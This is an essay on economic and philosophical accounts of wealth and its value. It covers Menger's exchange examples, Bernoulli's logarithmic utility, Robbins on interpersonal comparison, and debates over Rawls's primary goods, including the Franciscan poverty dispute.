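# Does Wealth Have to Mean the Same Thing to Everyone? Why Some Agents Value It and Others Do Not

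## What wealth is and what it means to value it

Wealth is the stock of things that an agent controls and can use, exchange or keep for later. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, usually a person or a household. Houses, fishing boats, herds of goats and savings accounts are all wealth. Money is the form of wealth that people most readily accept in exchange. Income is the flow that arrives over a period such as a month or a year, so a surgeon who spends all of a high salary has a large income but hardly any wealth.

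Some people accumulate wealth long after they could have stopped, others stop early, and a few take vows against owning anything. Why do agents differ in this way, and can many of them value wealth only if it means the same to all of them? Neither question has a clear answer until "wealth", "value" and "means the same" are defined, and all three are harder to define than they seem.

### Wealth, money and resources

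Writers have defined wealth differently. John Stuart Mill, in the *Preliminary Remarks* that open his *Principles of Political Economy*, counted "all useful or agreeable things which possess exchangeable value". Air doesn't count, because everyone gets it free. If someone monopolized the supply of air, he would become rich, and everyone else would become poorer by whatever they had to pay him. Mill therefore distinguished the wealth of an individual from the wealth of mankind. A banknote is wealth to the person who holds it because it gives her a claim on other people's goods, but if it were burned, the world would still have as many loaves and houses as before.

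An older view holds that a thing is wealth only to an owner who can benefit from it. In Xenophon's *The Economist*, a Greek dialogue about running an estate, Socrates leads a rich Athenian named Critobulus to this view. A horse that keeps throwing its rider is not wealth to him. A flute is wealth to a man who can play it, but no better than a stone to one who can't, unless he sells it. Even then, the money is wealth only if he knows how to use it.

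The economist Robbins (1932), in *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, reached a similar position by considering scarcity. Britain's guns, explosives and lathes were wealth at five to eleven on the morning of 11 November 1918. Ten minutes later, with the Armistice in force, they were an embarrassment, because people's wants had changed even though the goods were physically the same. For the same reason, he argued, goods that count as wealth among pleasure-seekers may not be wealth in a community of ascetics.

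Both views are partly right, but they cause problems here. If a thing is wealth only when it benefits its owner, then wealth benefits everyone who has it by definition, and we can't sensibly ask whether it does. Robbins noticed that, in his own usage, wealth would shrink if scarce goods multiplied until they were free, and he advised economists to avoid the word in strict work. Defining wealth in terms of control avoids both problems. The flute on the shelf is part of its owner's wealth because he could sell it, and we can still ask whether it does him any good.

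A resource is anything that can serve several goals but that an agent cannot use for one goal and still have for another. Robbins's example is Robinson Crusoe with a limited stock of wood. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire, he only needs to know how to build a good fire. Once he also wants a fence, he cannot use the logs he burns to build it, so he has to decide how much the fire and the fence are each worth to him. Most wealth is a resource in this sense. A free evening is also a resource, because it can go to overtime or to a child's school play, but it cannot be saved for later.

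### Kinds of value

A thing has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something else. Money is the standard example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, money is valued for the vanilla latte it buys, and the latte for its caffeine. The usual argument is that such a chain must eventually reach something with final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake. Many philosophers call this "intrinsic" value, but others reserve that word for value that comes from a thing's own internal properties. For example, a widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake because of its history, so an exact copy could not replace it.

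We can find where a chain ends by asking what is good about something, then what is good about each answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates this with helping people in need. The help is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, until the only answer left is that something is just good. Asked what is good about money, most people soon name something else, such as a warm house or a child's schooling, but a miser answers that money is just good.

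The miser values money for its own sake, but this does not show that money has final value, because he could be mistaken. Psychologists can study how he came to value it this way, but whether he is right is a question for ethics.

Agent-relative value is value for a particular agent, which need not be value for any other. Prescription spectacles, for example, are useful to the person whose eyes they fit and a hindrance to nearly everyone else. The *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* article gives the example of a villain's good health. One can accept that it is good for the villain and still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. A swindler's money may likewise be good for him without it being a good thing that he has it.

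Marginal utility is how much one more unit of a thing would serve an agent's aims, given what the agent already has. Marshall explained it with tea in his 1890 textbook, *Principles of Economics*. A man might pay ten shillings for a single pound of tea rather than go a year without any. At two shillings a pound, he buys ten pounds a year and stops, so the tenth pound is worth about two shillings to him and the eleventh is worth less. If tea were free, he would use no more than thirty pounds.

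His wish for tea is therefore a satiable goal, one that a finite amount of resources can fully achieve, so that more adds nothing. Marshall thought that every separate want has a limit of this kind but that the variety of wants is endless. A person who has enough tea can therefore still use money to satisfy other wants. Marshall nevertheless expected each extra pound to matter less as a person grew richer. He observed, for example, that a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work in heavier rain than a clerk on £300.

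### Four things "the same" could mean

Someone who says that wealth means the same to everyone could mean that it buys the same things for everyone, that it serves the same purposes for everyone, that one more unit is worth the same to everyone, or that everyone takes the same attitude to it. These claims are easy to confuse, and following a single sum of money helps to tell them apart.

Suppose four people in the same town each receive £10,000. The first is a parent who owes £10,000 on credit cards at 30 per cent annual interest. The second is a shipbuilder who has saved £190,000 towards a £200,000 crane. The third is a miser who has a million pounds in the bank and spends almost nothing. The fourth is a monk who has vowed to own nothing and whose monastery feeds and houses him.

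In a single market, £10,000 buys the same things for everyone. A dealer would sell the same second-hand van to anyone with that sum, and a monk's vow would not change the price. Buyers don't have to agree about anything for this to be true, because what money will buy depends on the sellers. It would stop being true if the dealer charged strangers double. Adam Smith called this power to buy goods "value in exchange" and distinguished it from "value in use". Mill took that distinction as his starting point in *The Principles of Political Economy*.

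Their purposes have almost nothing in common. The parent clears the debt and saves about £3,000 a year in interest, which may go on shoes and school trips. The shipbuilder buys the crane. The miser wants only to have the money. The monk has no use for it himself and will refuse it or pass it on.

Establishing whether one more pound is worth the same to each of them is harder than it looks. It is worth a lot to the parent until the debt is paid, and rather less afterwards. For the shipbuilder, however, the last £10,000 she needs to buy the crane is worth more than any of the nineteen sums of £10,000 before it. Marshall allowed for something like this when he wrote that one person's demand for hats or watches moves in leaps, which even out only across a large market. For the monk, another pound is worth nothing, or less than nothing if keeping it would break his vow.

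A miser who wants each new pound as much as the last looks like an exception to diminishing marginal utility. Marshall argued that the law describes a person at one moment, and that a man whose avarice grows with his hoard has become a different man. That may be so, but it also means that no evidence that takes time to collect can count against the law.

Comparing satisfaction between people raises a deeper difficulty. Robbins pointed out that a dispute about one man's preferences is easy to settle, since we can ask him or watch what he chooses. But if two men, one with an income of £1,000 and the other with £2,000, each insist that they get more satisfaction from their last pound than the other does, no test will decide between them. Robbins agreed that people make such comparisons all the time, but he thought the comparisons rested on convention and that science could not support them.

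The point also counts against Marshall's example of the clerks. The poorer clerk may walk because the fare matters more to him or because he minds the rain less. We can observe only the rate at which a person trades money for something else he cares about. That is enough for comparing the parent and the monk. The parent would work a night shift for £150. The monk would not do it for any sum if the money were to be his own, though he might well sit up all night with a sick man for no pay.

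People with different purposes for money can have much the same attitude toward it. The parent and the shipbuilder both see it as a tool and are glad to part with it for the right thing. The miser loves money, and the monk thinks it is dangerous. Robbins called the miser "the psychological monstrosity" and assumed that nearly everyone wants money only to pass it on. In a footnote, though, he conceded that the power to buy things may itself become an objective, without saying how common this is.

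### Useful to an agent, wanted by an agent, worth the cost

"Everybody values wealth" is as unclear as "wealth means the same to everyone". It may mean that wealth would be useful to everybody, that everybody wants it, or that everybody is willing to work, take risks or give up other things to get it. People often treat these claims as the same, but each can be true of someone while the others are false.

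Wealth can be useful to someone who does not want it. A twenty-year-old who never thinks about a pension would still be better off with one at seventy. People can also want things that would not serve them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle that she believes holds gin, but it holds petrol. Xenophon thought that money could be like this. When Socrates asks what good money does a man who spends it on ruining himself, Critobulus answers that it does none, unless a poisonous plant also counts as wealth.

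People can also want wealth without pursuing it. Critobulus knows men of good family who have the skill and the means to enlarge their estates, but who pray for prosperity and will not work for it. Socrates blames vices such as idleness and gambling. *Instrumental Rationality* offers a kinder explanation with the example of a person who ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay. She may have some reason to fly, but the cost outweighs it. An onlooker may be unable to tell her from someone who cannot be bothered to go, since neither gets on the plane.

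Agents can even accumulate wealth without pursuing it, as employees do when their employer pays part of their salary into a pension they never asked for.

Marshall acknowledged that economists can measure neither desires nor the satisfaction that follows from them. The two may differ a good deal, because some desires are impulsive or habitual and many rest on hopes that are never fulfilled. Economists therefore measure what a person will pay and use that figure for both the desire and the satisfaction, "with all its faults". A price is good evidence that somebody will bear a cost, but we need further argument to infer what she wants, and then to infer from this what would do her good.

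### The two questions and the evidence on them

The question is whether many agents can value wealth only if it means the same to all of them. With four senses of "the same" and three of "value", it has twelve versions, which may have different answers. Much of the work on this question is theoretical. Economists model how people who value things differently can trade with one another. Political philosophers ask whether wealth helps with every plan of life, as John Rawls presumed when he put it among his "primary goods". Decision theorists ask what an agent would seek if we knew nothing about its goals. Such arguments can show what follows from an assumption, but not that the assumption is true of anybody. Fieldwork is useful for that, since an anthropologist may find a place where money does not buy the things people there care about most.

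The question of why some people keep accumulating wealth while others stop is at least as old as Xenophon's dialogue. Socrates values everything he owns, including his house, at five minae and says he is rich enough. Critobulus owns more than a hundred times as much, but Socrates reckons that even three times that wealth would barely make him well off. Critobulus has to pay for sacrifices, banquets, choruses and, in wartime, ships, and he has a reputation to live up to. These demands, rather than greed, are why he needs over three hundred times what Socrates finds ample. Socrates also has friends who would help him if he ran short, a form of security that a valuation of his house would not include.

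A dialogue can suggest explanations, and philosophical accounts of motivation describe how a means might turn into an end, but neither shows how common these cases are. Researchers can survey people about how much they want, though the answers don't commit respondents to anything. Household records show what people hold but not why, since a saver who fears illness and a saver who loves money may have identical bank statements. In an experiment, a researcher can change one circumstance at a time and watch the effect, but usually over an hour or two and with small sums, whereas a fortune may take forty years to build.

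## Economic theory on trade between people who value things differently

If every good had one true worth, a fair trade would exchange goods of equal worth and leave neither side richer. Several leading economists before 1870 believed something close to this, and they traced a good's worth to what it took to make it. Adam Smith imagined a nation of hunters where killing a beaver takes twice as much labour as killing a deer, and he thought one beaver there would naturally exchange for two deer. David Ricardo built an economic theory on the labour that goods require. Karl Marx used a version of this theory to argue that employers' profits come from their workers' unpaid labour.

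ECAEF's *Where value actually comes from. Carl Menger*, an essay from a foundation that promotes the Austrian school of economics, oversimplifies when it presents all three as believing that value is "embedded in objects". Smith applied the beaver rule only to a society without landlords or employers, and the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser, in *Natural Value*, complained that Smith had two contradictory theories of value, one philosophical and one empirical. Marx held that nothing has value unless it is useful to somebody. But all three did think that, over time, the rate at which goods exchange depends on the conditions of their production, which are the same whoever is buying.

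Carl Menger's *Principles of Economics* (1871) started from the buyer and argued that value is a judgement people make about how much depends on their having a thing. A man living in a forest with several hundred thousand trees, who needs about twenty a year for timber, loses nothing if a fire burns a thousand of them. If the forest also has ten fruit trees and he eats all their fruit, he can't spare even one, though no labour went into either kind of tree. A village that needs a thousand pails of water a day from a brook that carries a hundred thousand will put no value on a single pail. If a drought cuts the flow to five hundred, every pail matters, though the water itself is the same.

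Menger concluded that neither the labour that went into a good nor the labour needed to replace it ever determines its value. Cost still affects value indirectly, through supply. If breeders can't recover what they spend on raising horses, they will raise fewer, and each remaining horse will matter more to whoever has it. A labour theorist may therefore predict many prices rather well, but to explain why two people trade, we have to look at what each of them wants.

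### How both sides gain

People trade when each has something that the other values more. Two farmers with plenty of the same barley have no such reason to trade, and Menger thought that anyone who saw them passing a hundred bushels back and forth would take them for madmen. He showed how trade does work with the example of two frontiersmen who live alone in a forest and have exactly the same needs.

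In Menger's example, one man has six horses and one cow, and another has one horse and six cows. Each man needs one horse to grow enough food to live. A second horse gives his family an adequate diet, a third hauls timber and firewood, a fourth is for pleasure, a fifth is a spare, and a sixth is useless. Menger scored these horses 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and scored cows the same way. The table shows the first man's position after each swap of one horse for one cow.

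| Swaps made | Horses | Cows | Value of horses | Value of cows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The second man's totals are the same, with horses and cows reversed. After two swaps each man is 60 points better off, although the forest still holds seven horses and seven cows. A third swap would gain them nothing, and a fourth would make both worse off. If each kind of animal were worth the same to both men, one man could gain from a swap only what the other lost.

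The frontiersmen differ only in what they own. Differences in purpose can also give people a reason to trade. Suppose that two neighbours own three horses and three cows each, but one is a carter and the other makes cheese. The carter values a fourth horse at 40 and his third cow at 10. The cheesemaker values a fourth cow at 40 and her third horse at 10. They swap his cow for her horse, and each gains 30. If both made cheese, they would have no reason to trade.

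At the start, the first frontiersman would give up to three horses, worth 30 to him in all, for a second cow worth 40. The second frontiersman would trade his useless sixth cow for one horse. Any price from one to three horses leaves both better off, so the price, and who benefits most, depends on how well they bargain.

ECAEF goes further and claims that both sides always gain from voluntary exchange. Menger was more careful, noting that people can be wrong about what a good will do for them. He called the value they mistakenly see in it "imaginary value". A man who swaps a cow for coloured water because he believes it will cure his cough expects to gain but ends up worse off.

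### Money without a shared purpose

Each of the frontiersmen happened to have what the other wanted. Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), considered a more common case, in which A needs something that B has, B needs something that C has, and C needs something that A has. A three-way exchange would give all of them what they need, but no two of them can make a trade that satisfies both.

His solution begins with the fact that some goods are easier to sell than others. A man who has to sell his corn today in an organised market will lose at most a few pence on the whole lot. If he has to sell an astronomical instrument or some Sanskrit manuscripts, he may lose most of what he paid. So someone who brings an astronomical instrument to market and wants boots would do well to accept corn or silver for it, even if he needs neither, because the bootmaker is more likely to take those than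 the instrument.

Menger thought that the shrewdest traders were the first to accept goods like silver in order to trade them later. Others saw them prosper and copied them, and the practice became customary. Each person who accepted silver made it safer for the next to do so. Silver and gold had an early advantage because many people wanted them for ornaments and they are easy to carry, divide and store.

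Once people generally accept silver as payment, a seller needs to believe only that others will accept it from him, and he doesn't have to know what they will do with it. A brewer can sell beer to a gambler and donate the money to a chapel whose minister preaches against drinking and gambling. All three accept the same coin at the same value, and none of them has to approve of what the others want it for.

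It is uncertain whether money actually began this way. Menger argued that if governments or assemblies had created money by agreement, people would have remembered such a major event, and he found no reliable record of one. There is also no record of the shrewd traders he credited instead. He accepted that states later improved money by minting reliable coins and deciding which metals counted as legal payment. The mechanism would work the same way whoever started it.

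Money does need some shared wants at the beginning, because nobody would have accepted the first piece of silver as payment if nobody had wanted silver rings or cups. People now accept banknotes even though they have no such use. Money also buys only what is for sale, and societies disagree about what should be for sale.

### Bernoulli's ticket and his prisoner

People who pay the same price may give up very different amounts of what they care about. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made this point in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738) to correct how his colleagues valued gambles. They multiplied each possible prize by its probability and added the results, which gives the same answer for everyone. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with even odds of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats by the usual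 method. Bernoulli thought the poor man would still be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

To explain this, he proposed that the utility of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the fortune a person already has. If x is the fortune, y is utility and b is a constant, then dy = b dx/x. Adding up these small gains from a starting fortune a gives y = b log(x/a). Under this rule, going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to 200,000. To value a gamble, we average the utilities of the fortunes it could leave a person with, then find the certain fortune whose utility equals that average. For two equally likely outcomes, that fortune is the square root of the product of the two possible fortunes.

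Bernoulli counted earning power as part of a person's fortune. If a beggar would accept no less than 100 ducats to give up begging for good, his fortune is 100 ducats, even if he has no money. If this beggar has the ticket, he will end up with either 100 ducats or 20,100, and the square root of 100 × 20,100 is about 1,418. The ticket therefore adds about 1,318 ducats to his fortune, and an offer of 9,000 is almost seven times what it is worth to him.

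Suppose a lottery ticket has an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A man with 100,000 ducats who buys it for 9,000 will end up with 91,000 or 111,000. This is as good as having about 100,504 for certain, so he gains about 504 ducats. He could pay as much as 9,501 before the purchase made him worse off. By the same arithmetic, at a price of 9,000, any owner with less than 40,500 ducats besides the ticket would benefit from selling, and anyone with more than 49,500 would benefit from buying.

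Bernoulli found the same pattern in marine insurance. A St Petersburg merchant expects goods from Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles, and he knows that five in every hundred ships sink on the way at that time of year. His average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer should offer it only if he has at least 14,243. When both conditions hold, the contract benefits both men, even if they agree about the odds and want money for the same things.

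Bernoulli described a case that does not fit his own logarithmic rule, because the rule leaves out what the money is for. A rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Bernoulli observed that this man may value a gain of 2,000 ducats more than someone poorer would. Under the rule, he should value it less than a man with 1,000 ducats does, since it would double his fortune but triple the other man's.

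The prisoner's attitude to risk would also be odd. Bernoulli wrote that anyone who stakes his entire fortune is a simpleton, however much he could win. But if 2,000 ducats are little use in a cell, the prisoner would be sensible to stake all of them on a coin toss for the other 2,000 he needs.

Such cases are surely more common than Bernoulli suggested when he called them "exceedingly rare exceptions". The shipbuilder who needs a last £10,000 for her crane is in the prisoner's position, with less at stake, and so is a family saving for a deposit on a house. Two people with equal fortunes may therefore value another £1,000 very differently.

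### Disliking risk and wanting money less

On Bernoulli's account, the beggar sells his ticket because the second ten thousand ducats would do less for him than the first. He might also sell it because he hates gambling. In expected utility theory, which descends from Bernoulli's method, people choose the gamble with the highest average utility. Economists have generally assumed that this theory cannot separate the two explanations. The economist Menahem Yaari complained in 1987 that it leaves a person's attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together", and he proposed a different theory to separate them.

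Alaoui and Penta (2025), in the working paper *What's in a u?*, argue that we can separate what money is worth to a person from his attitude to risk. They imagine a second good that can serve as a yardstick. Each additional unit of it is always worth the same to him, and having more of it never changes which gambles for money he prefers. We could find out what money is worth to him, without any gambling, by asking how much of this good he would accept in place of each sum of money, m. Call that amount f(m). His choices between gambles then reveal a second function, g, which covers only his attitude to risk. His utility is g(f(m)).

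Because the yardstick must not affect his gambling, g can take only one form, described by a single number, α. If α is positive, he dislikes risk as such; if it is zero, he is indifferent to it; and if it is negative, he enjoys it. The standard measure of his risk aversion at a given sum m is α f′(m) − f″(m)/f′(m). The first term is his dislike of risk multiplied by how much one more unit of money matters to him. The second is the rate at which the value of additional money falls.

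A man who values every ducat equally but dislikes risk, with α equal to one ten-thousandth, would value Bernoulli's ticket at about 5,662 ducats. He would therefore sell it for 9,000, as the beggar does. A broker who buys from both men cannot tell from the sales that one of them would value another ducat just as much if he had a million.

This may explain some behaviour that has puzzled economists. Many have inferred that a firm that cares only about profit must be indifferent to risk, because it should value every dollar equally, yet firms buy insurance. Alaoui and Penta also describe a Formula 1 driver so rich that each extra euro is worth about the same to him. He insures his property and spreads his investments, but takes enormous risks on the track. In their view, he may dislike risk in both places, but each additional success in racing matters more to him than the last, by enough to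 outweigh his dislike. *Pure Risk*, by Dillenberger and Lu, offers a model in which a person's dislike of risk can differ between domains, so the driver could mind risk less on the track than with his money.

Measuring a person's dislike of risk separately from how quickly extra money loses value to them requires a real good to serve as the yardstick, one whose units they all value equally. For a firm, its own currency will do. For a person, Alaoui and Penta suggest something like the number of strangers who each receive a small gift, on the assumption that the person cares equally about every stranger. Gambles for money alone can't separate the two, because their proof implies that any consistent set of choices between such gambles also fits a person with no dislike of risk as such.

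### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Bernoulli assumed that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Many English economists later used this idea to argue for redistribution. They reasoned that if each additional pound is worth less to a person than the one before, then a pound is worth less to the rich than to the poor, and moving it from rich to poor increases total satisfaction as long as production does not fall.

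Robbins thought the argument failed at its second step. Diminishing marginal utility concerns one person's ranking of his own options, but the argument needs a common scale for two people. The theory of exchange doesn't use such a scale. Someone buying a loaf for sixpence compares the bread with whatever else sixpence would buy, and the baker makes a similar comparison. Neither they nor an economist needs to know whether the buyer enjoys the bread more than the baker enjoys the sixpence.

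Menger's example of the two frontiersmen shows why prices cannot provide a common scale for comparing how much different people value things. If we multiply all of the second man's scores by a thousand, so that his first cow is worth 50,000, he still accepts and refuses exactly the same swaps, and nothing either man does would reveal the change. The constant b in Bernoulli's formula drops out of the ticket's price in the same way, so a miser who cares ten times as much about every ducat as his equally rich neighbour will sell the ticket for the same sum.

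Governments still have to compare what money means to different people. Choosing between a tax that takes the same sum from everyone and one that takes a larger share from the rich requires some view of what the money means to each of them, or some other principle for sharing the burden. Robbins conceded that, for public finance, Western democracies agree to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He regarded this as a convention, and admitted that he could not refute someone who claimed that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one.

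Some economists openly assumed that different people's wants can be compared. Irving Fisher, in his contribution to *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark*, used the budgets of average families and assumed that the wants of different groups are "practically comparable". This gives policymakers a comparison they can use, but the budgets cannot show that the assumption is true.

Robbins's position was also less restrictive than it can sound. Colander argues in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins wanted to keep value judgements out of economic science but thought that applied policy had to include them. On that reading, a minister may tax the rich more heavily because a pound matters less to them, as long as she defends this as a moral judgement.

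### Where the preferences come from

All these theories begin with people who already want things. Menger acknowledged that our needs arise at least partly from our will or habits, but he was interested in what follows once we have them. Bernoulli noticed that one ducat can mean more to a rich man than many ducats mean to a poorer, more generous one. He set such differences aside because he was considering a single person at different levels of wealth.

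Robbins held as a principle that economists are concerned with how people's means limit what they can achieve, not with the ends themselves, noble or base. In *Quotation of the Day*, the economist Donald Boudreaux (DBx, 2023) called this point almost trite to anyone well trained in economics.

It is useful that the theory doesn't ask why people value what they do, because the same analysis can then cover a trade between two people however different their morals. But economists who rely on this theory alone cannot explain why one of two brothers with equal inheritances keeps adding to his while the other gives his away. They can describe the first brother by putting wealth itself into his utility function, but they could describe a stamp collector the same way by putting in stamps, so this doesn't explain why the brother values wealth.

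Robbins's own example was family size. When he wrote, Europeans were having so few children that he reckoned only a few hundred thousand people would be left on the continent after a few millennia at the same rate. He did not know whether this would continue or whether new faiths and ideas of a good life would reverse it. He thought an economist could work out the effects of such a change once it had happened, but had no technique for predicting "these permutations of the spirit".

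## Whether wealth is useful for every plan of life

Economists can explain how people with different aims trade, but not whether more wealth would serve all of those aims. John Rawls needed an answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971) because he wanted rules for sharing wealth that people with very different aims could accept. He counted income and wealth among the "primary goods", which he assumed a rational person wants whatever else they want. The other primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities and a sense of one's own worth.

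### Choosing without knowing one's own aims

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but they don't know their own class, talents or attitude to risk, or even what they want out of life. One may turn out to be a banker and another a hermit. Rawls hid these facts to make the choice fair, since someone who knew they were rich could hold out for rules that favoured the rich.

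People choosing the rules of a society can't easily tell which rules would serve them if they don't know their own aims. Rawls replied that each of them at least knows he has some plan of life, and that most plans are easier to carry out with more freedom and more money. Each therefore assumes he would rather have more of these primary goods than less, and ranks possible societies by how much of them he could expect.

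The choosers would begin with equal shares, because nobody has a reason to expect more or to accept less. Suppose equal shares would give everyone £20,000 a year, while paying some people £60,000 would raise output enough to give the poorest £25,000. Rawls thought everyone would agree to the inequality, because even the poorest would gain and, he assumed, rational people do not suffer from envy. He called the resulting rule, which allows inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the people who have least, the difference principle.

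Rawls accepted that, once the veil of ignorance lifts, some of the choosers may find they have religious or other reasons not to want a larger share. He thought it was still rational for them to ask for one, since "they are not compelled to accept more if they do not wish to". His argument depends on this brief remark, which assumes that people can refuse unwanted wealth without any disadvantage.

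Suppose people can refuse unwanted wealth without setting back their plans. Let V(w) be how well a person's plan goes when he keeps an amount of wealth w. Someone whose share is W can keep any amount up to W, so he keeps whichever amount makes V largest. A bigger W gives him more amounts to choose from and takes none away, so he can't end up worse off, even if his plan goes best when w is zero. But if his plan does go best at zero and refusing sets it back by c, he ends up with V(0) − c when he refuses and would have been better off without the offer. Rawls's choosers can't ignore such people on the grounds that they are rare, because he gave the choosers no way to estimate the odds of turning out to be one.

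### Friars who would not own their bread

The Franciscan friars of the Middle Ages tried to refuse wealth altogether. Francis of Assisi's rule of 1223 forbade them to accept coins or to own a house or anything else. They still needed food and shelter, so the popes agreed to own what donors gave them. In 1279 Pope Nicholas III ruled that the friars had only the "simple use" of these things. A friar could eat a loaf of bread, but it belonged to the Roman Church, and he had no legal right to it.

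Pope John XXII ended much of this arrangement in 1322. One person can own a horse while another rides it, because the owner can get the horse back. John argued that food is different, since eating a loaf leaves its supposed owner with nothing. He asked who could seriously believe that Rome had meant to keep ownership of a friar's egg or piece of cheese. He also denied that anyone could justly consume a thing without some right to it, so if he was correct, even friars owned the food they ate.

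The philosopher William of Ockham, himself a Franciscan, replied that permission is enough. A poor man at a rich man's table may eat what is in front of him, though he can't sue if his host takes the plate away. Ockham was surely right that people can eat food they don't own, since dinner guests do it all the time. But the friars still needed someone else to own their food until they ate it, and when the pope no longer wanted to, they could not make him continue.

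Refusing ownership therefore takes other people's help and a legal system that allows it. In the society Rawls described, the friars would probably manage, because freedom of conscience takes priority over wealth and a charity could own the friary on their behalf. Refusing would still burden them slightly.

The pope and the friars agreed that even a life devoted to poverty required bread, cloth and a roof. This supports Rawls's view that some means are useful for any plan of life, but not his further assumption that more is better. If wealth is what a person controls, a friar who kept a loaf in his cell for the next day had a little wealth, even if he didn't own it. He had given up the power to sell the loaf, or to keep it if the owner wanted it back.

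### Neighbours who want more

Someone who refuses his share of wealth still has to live among people who accept theirs. Adina Schwartz raised an objection of this kind in 1973, which Adrian Piper summarises in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Because Rawls's choosers prefer more wealth to less, they would help to create a society based on that preference. One of them might then discover that she is a socialist and find such a society unacceptable. She can turn down a bonus herself, but a workers' cooperative in her town may still close if her friends leave it for better-paid jobs.

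Rawls had warned readers not to confuse the motives of his choosers with those of real citizens. The choosers ask for more wealth only because they don't know their aims. People who live under the rules may be generous, devout or uninterested in money. Piper adds that Schwartz, like several other critics, treats the choosers as people who will go on to live in the society and may regret what they agreed to. On Rawls's account, the veil of ignorance is a way of reasoning that anyone can adopt at any time, including a socialist who knows what she believes, so nobody makes the choice first and discovers her beliefs later.

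This deals with the regret, but the socialist may still have a complaint. She has to live under rules that use higher pay to increase production, and she may think these rules make her neighbours greedier. If they do, Rawls's choosers know enough psychology to foresee it. But they rank societies by primary goods, and a neighbour's greed need not reduce anybody's share of those, so they would have no obvious reason to mind it.

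Thomas Nagel made a broader charge, also in 1973. According to Piper, he argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic aims over those that depend on relations between people. A stamp collector can use an extra £1,000 whatever his neighbours think of stamps. The money is much less useful to a woman who wants to live in a village where families share land and help each other through bad years, because she needs other families to want this too.

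The philosopher Will Kymlicka defended Rawls by arguing that such a woman has to persuade others to share her way of life. If they freely prefer another, she can't fairly complain that hers has become expensive. János Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, answers that people can destroy a shared way of life without wanting to lose it. Suppose that villagers with good harvests give food to those with bad ones. One year, a farmer with a surplus sells part of it in town instead. He expects the others to go on giving and to help him when his own crops fail. But the other farmers with surpluses make the same calculation. Families with bad harvests then have to borrow to eat, and in later years they have nothing to spare for others. The gifts stop, although every farmer was counting on them to continue.

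Kis thinks that people who would restrict property rights to protect communal life are mistaken, and he doesn't conclude that the law should stop the farmers from selling. His example is imaginary, so it isn't evidence of how often villages change in this way. But it shows that a person can keep his habits and refuse all the new money, yet still lose the way of life he valued because other people accepted the money.

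Rawls later accepted that no scheme could suit every aim. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he wrote that a society neither can nor should help everyone pursue any goal they like, since some people want to oppress others. He thought it enough to leave room for a wide range of worthwhile lives. Individuals and associations must adjust their aims to the means they can fairly expect. The woman who wants a sharing village may look for others who want one, but she can't require everyone else to join. That is a reasonable view of what people owe each other, but wealth may still serve the collector's aims far better than hers.

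### One pair of boots

Other people may have no objection to wealth but already have enough of it. In *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, the economist Anthony de Jasay describes a plan of life that is like climbing Piz Palü, a mountain in the Alps. The climber needs a pair of boots but has no use for a second. If primary goods such as wealth are like boots, there is some critical amount below which the plan fails and above which more wealth adds nothing. Aristotle also thought that a household needs only a limited amount of wealth.

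De Jasay used the boots to show what he saw as an inconsistency in Rawls's argument. Rawls had suggested that his choosers care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum and could hardly accept less. A climber thinks about boots this way, but this attitude does not explain why the choosers would want the poorest people's share to be as large as possible rather than just large enough.

It also has odd results in a poor society. Suppose X is £20,000 a year. One set of rules guarantees everyone £15,000, while another gives half the people £25,000 and the other half £10,000. A person whose plan fails completely below £20,000 should choose the second set, because £15,000 is as useless to her as £10,000 and the second set gives her a chance of £25,000. Yet Rawls's difference principle favours the first. Rawls expected a just and reasonably efficient society to be able to guarantee enough, but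 De Jasay pointed out that a society can be efficient and still poor.

He concluded that Rawls could not have meant that primary goods are like a climber's boots, which she stops needing more of once she has them. Rawls must have meant that people always want more primary goods, though less urgently once they have a decent amount, and that they want them partly for the enjoyment they bring. De Jasay noted that Rawls described a plan of life as a mosaic of smaller plans. The climber may also want to raise two children and learn the cello. A person with many such aims can use more money long after she has bought her boots.

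Rawls has another possible answer, which works even if every plan is all-or-nothing. Suppose that one plan needs £10,000, another £50,000 and a third £500,000, and that a chooser doesn't know which is hers. She should prefer £60,000 to £20,000, because the extra £40,000 would make the second plan possible. It would make no difference to the first, which she could already afford, or to the third, which she still couldn't. Formal results about agents with unknown goals develop this kind of reasoning. Here it gives her a reason to want more wealth only up to £500,000, the cost of the most expensive plan. More money than that wouldn't help her, but it wouldn't hurt her either, provided that she can leave it unused.

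### From what people want to what citizens need

Kis argues that Rawls's original version fails because primary goods do not suit every plan. The choosers would know that more wealth might hinder some aims, but not whether theirs were among them, so they couldn't tell whether to ask for more. Lifting the veil of ignorance would solve that problem but make the choice unfair, because people who know their aims and circumstances can bargain for their own advantage.

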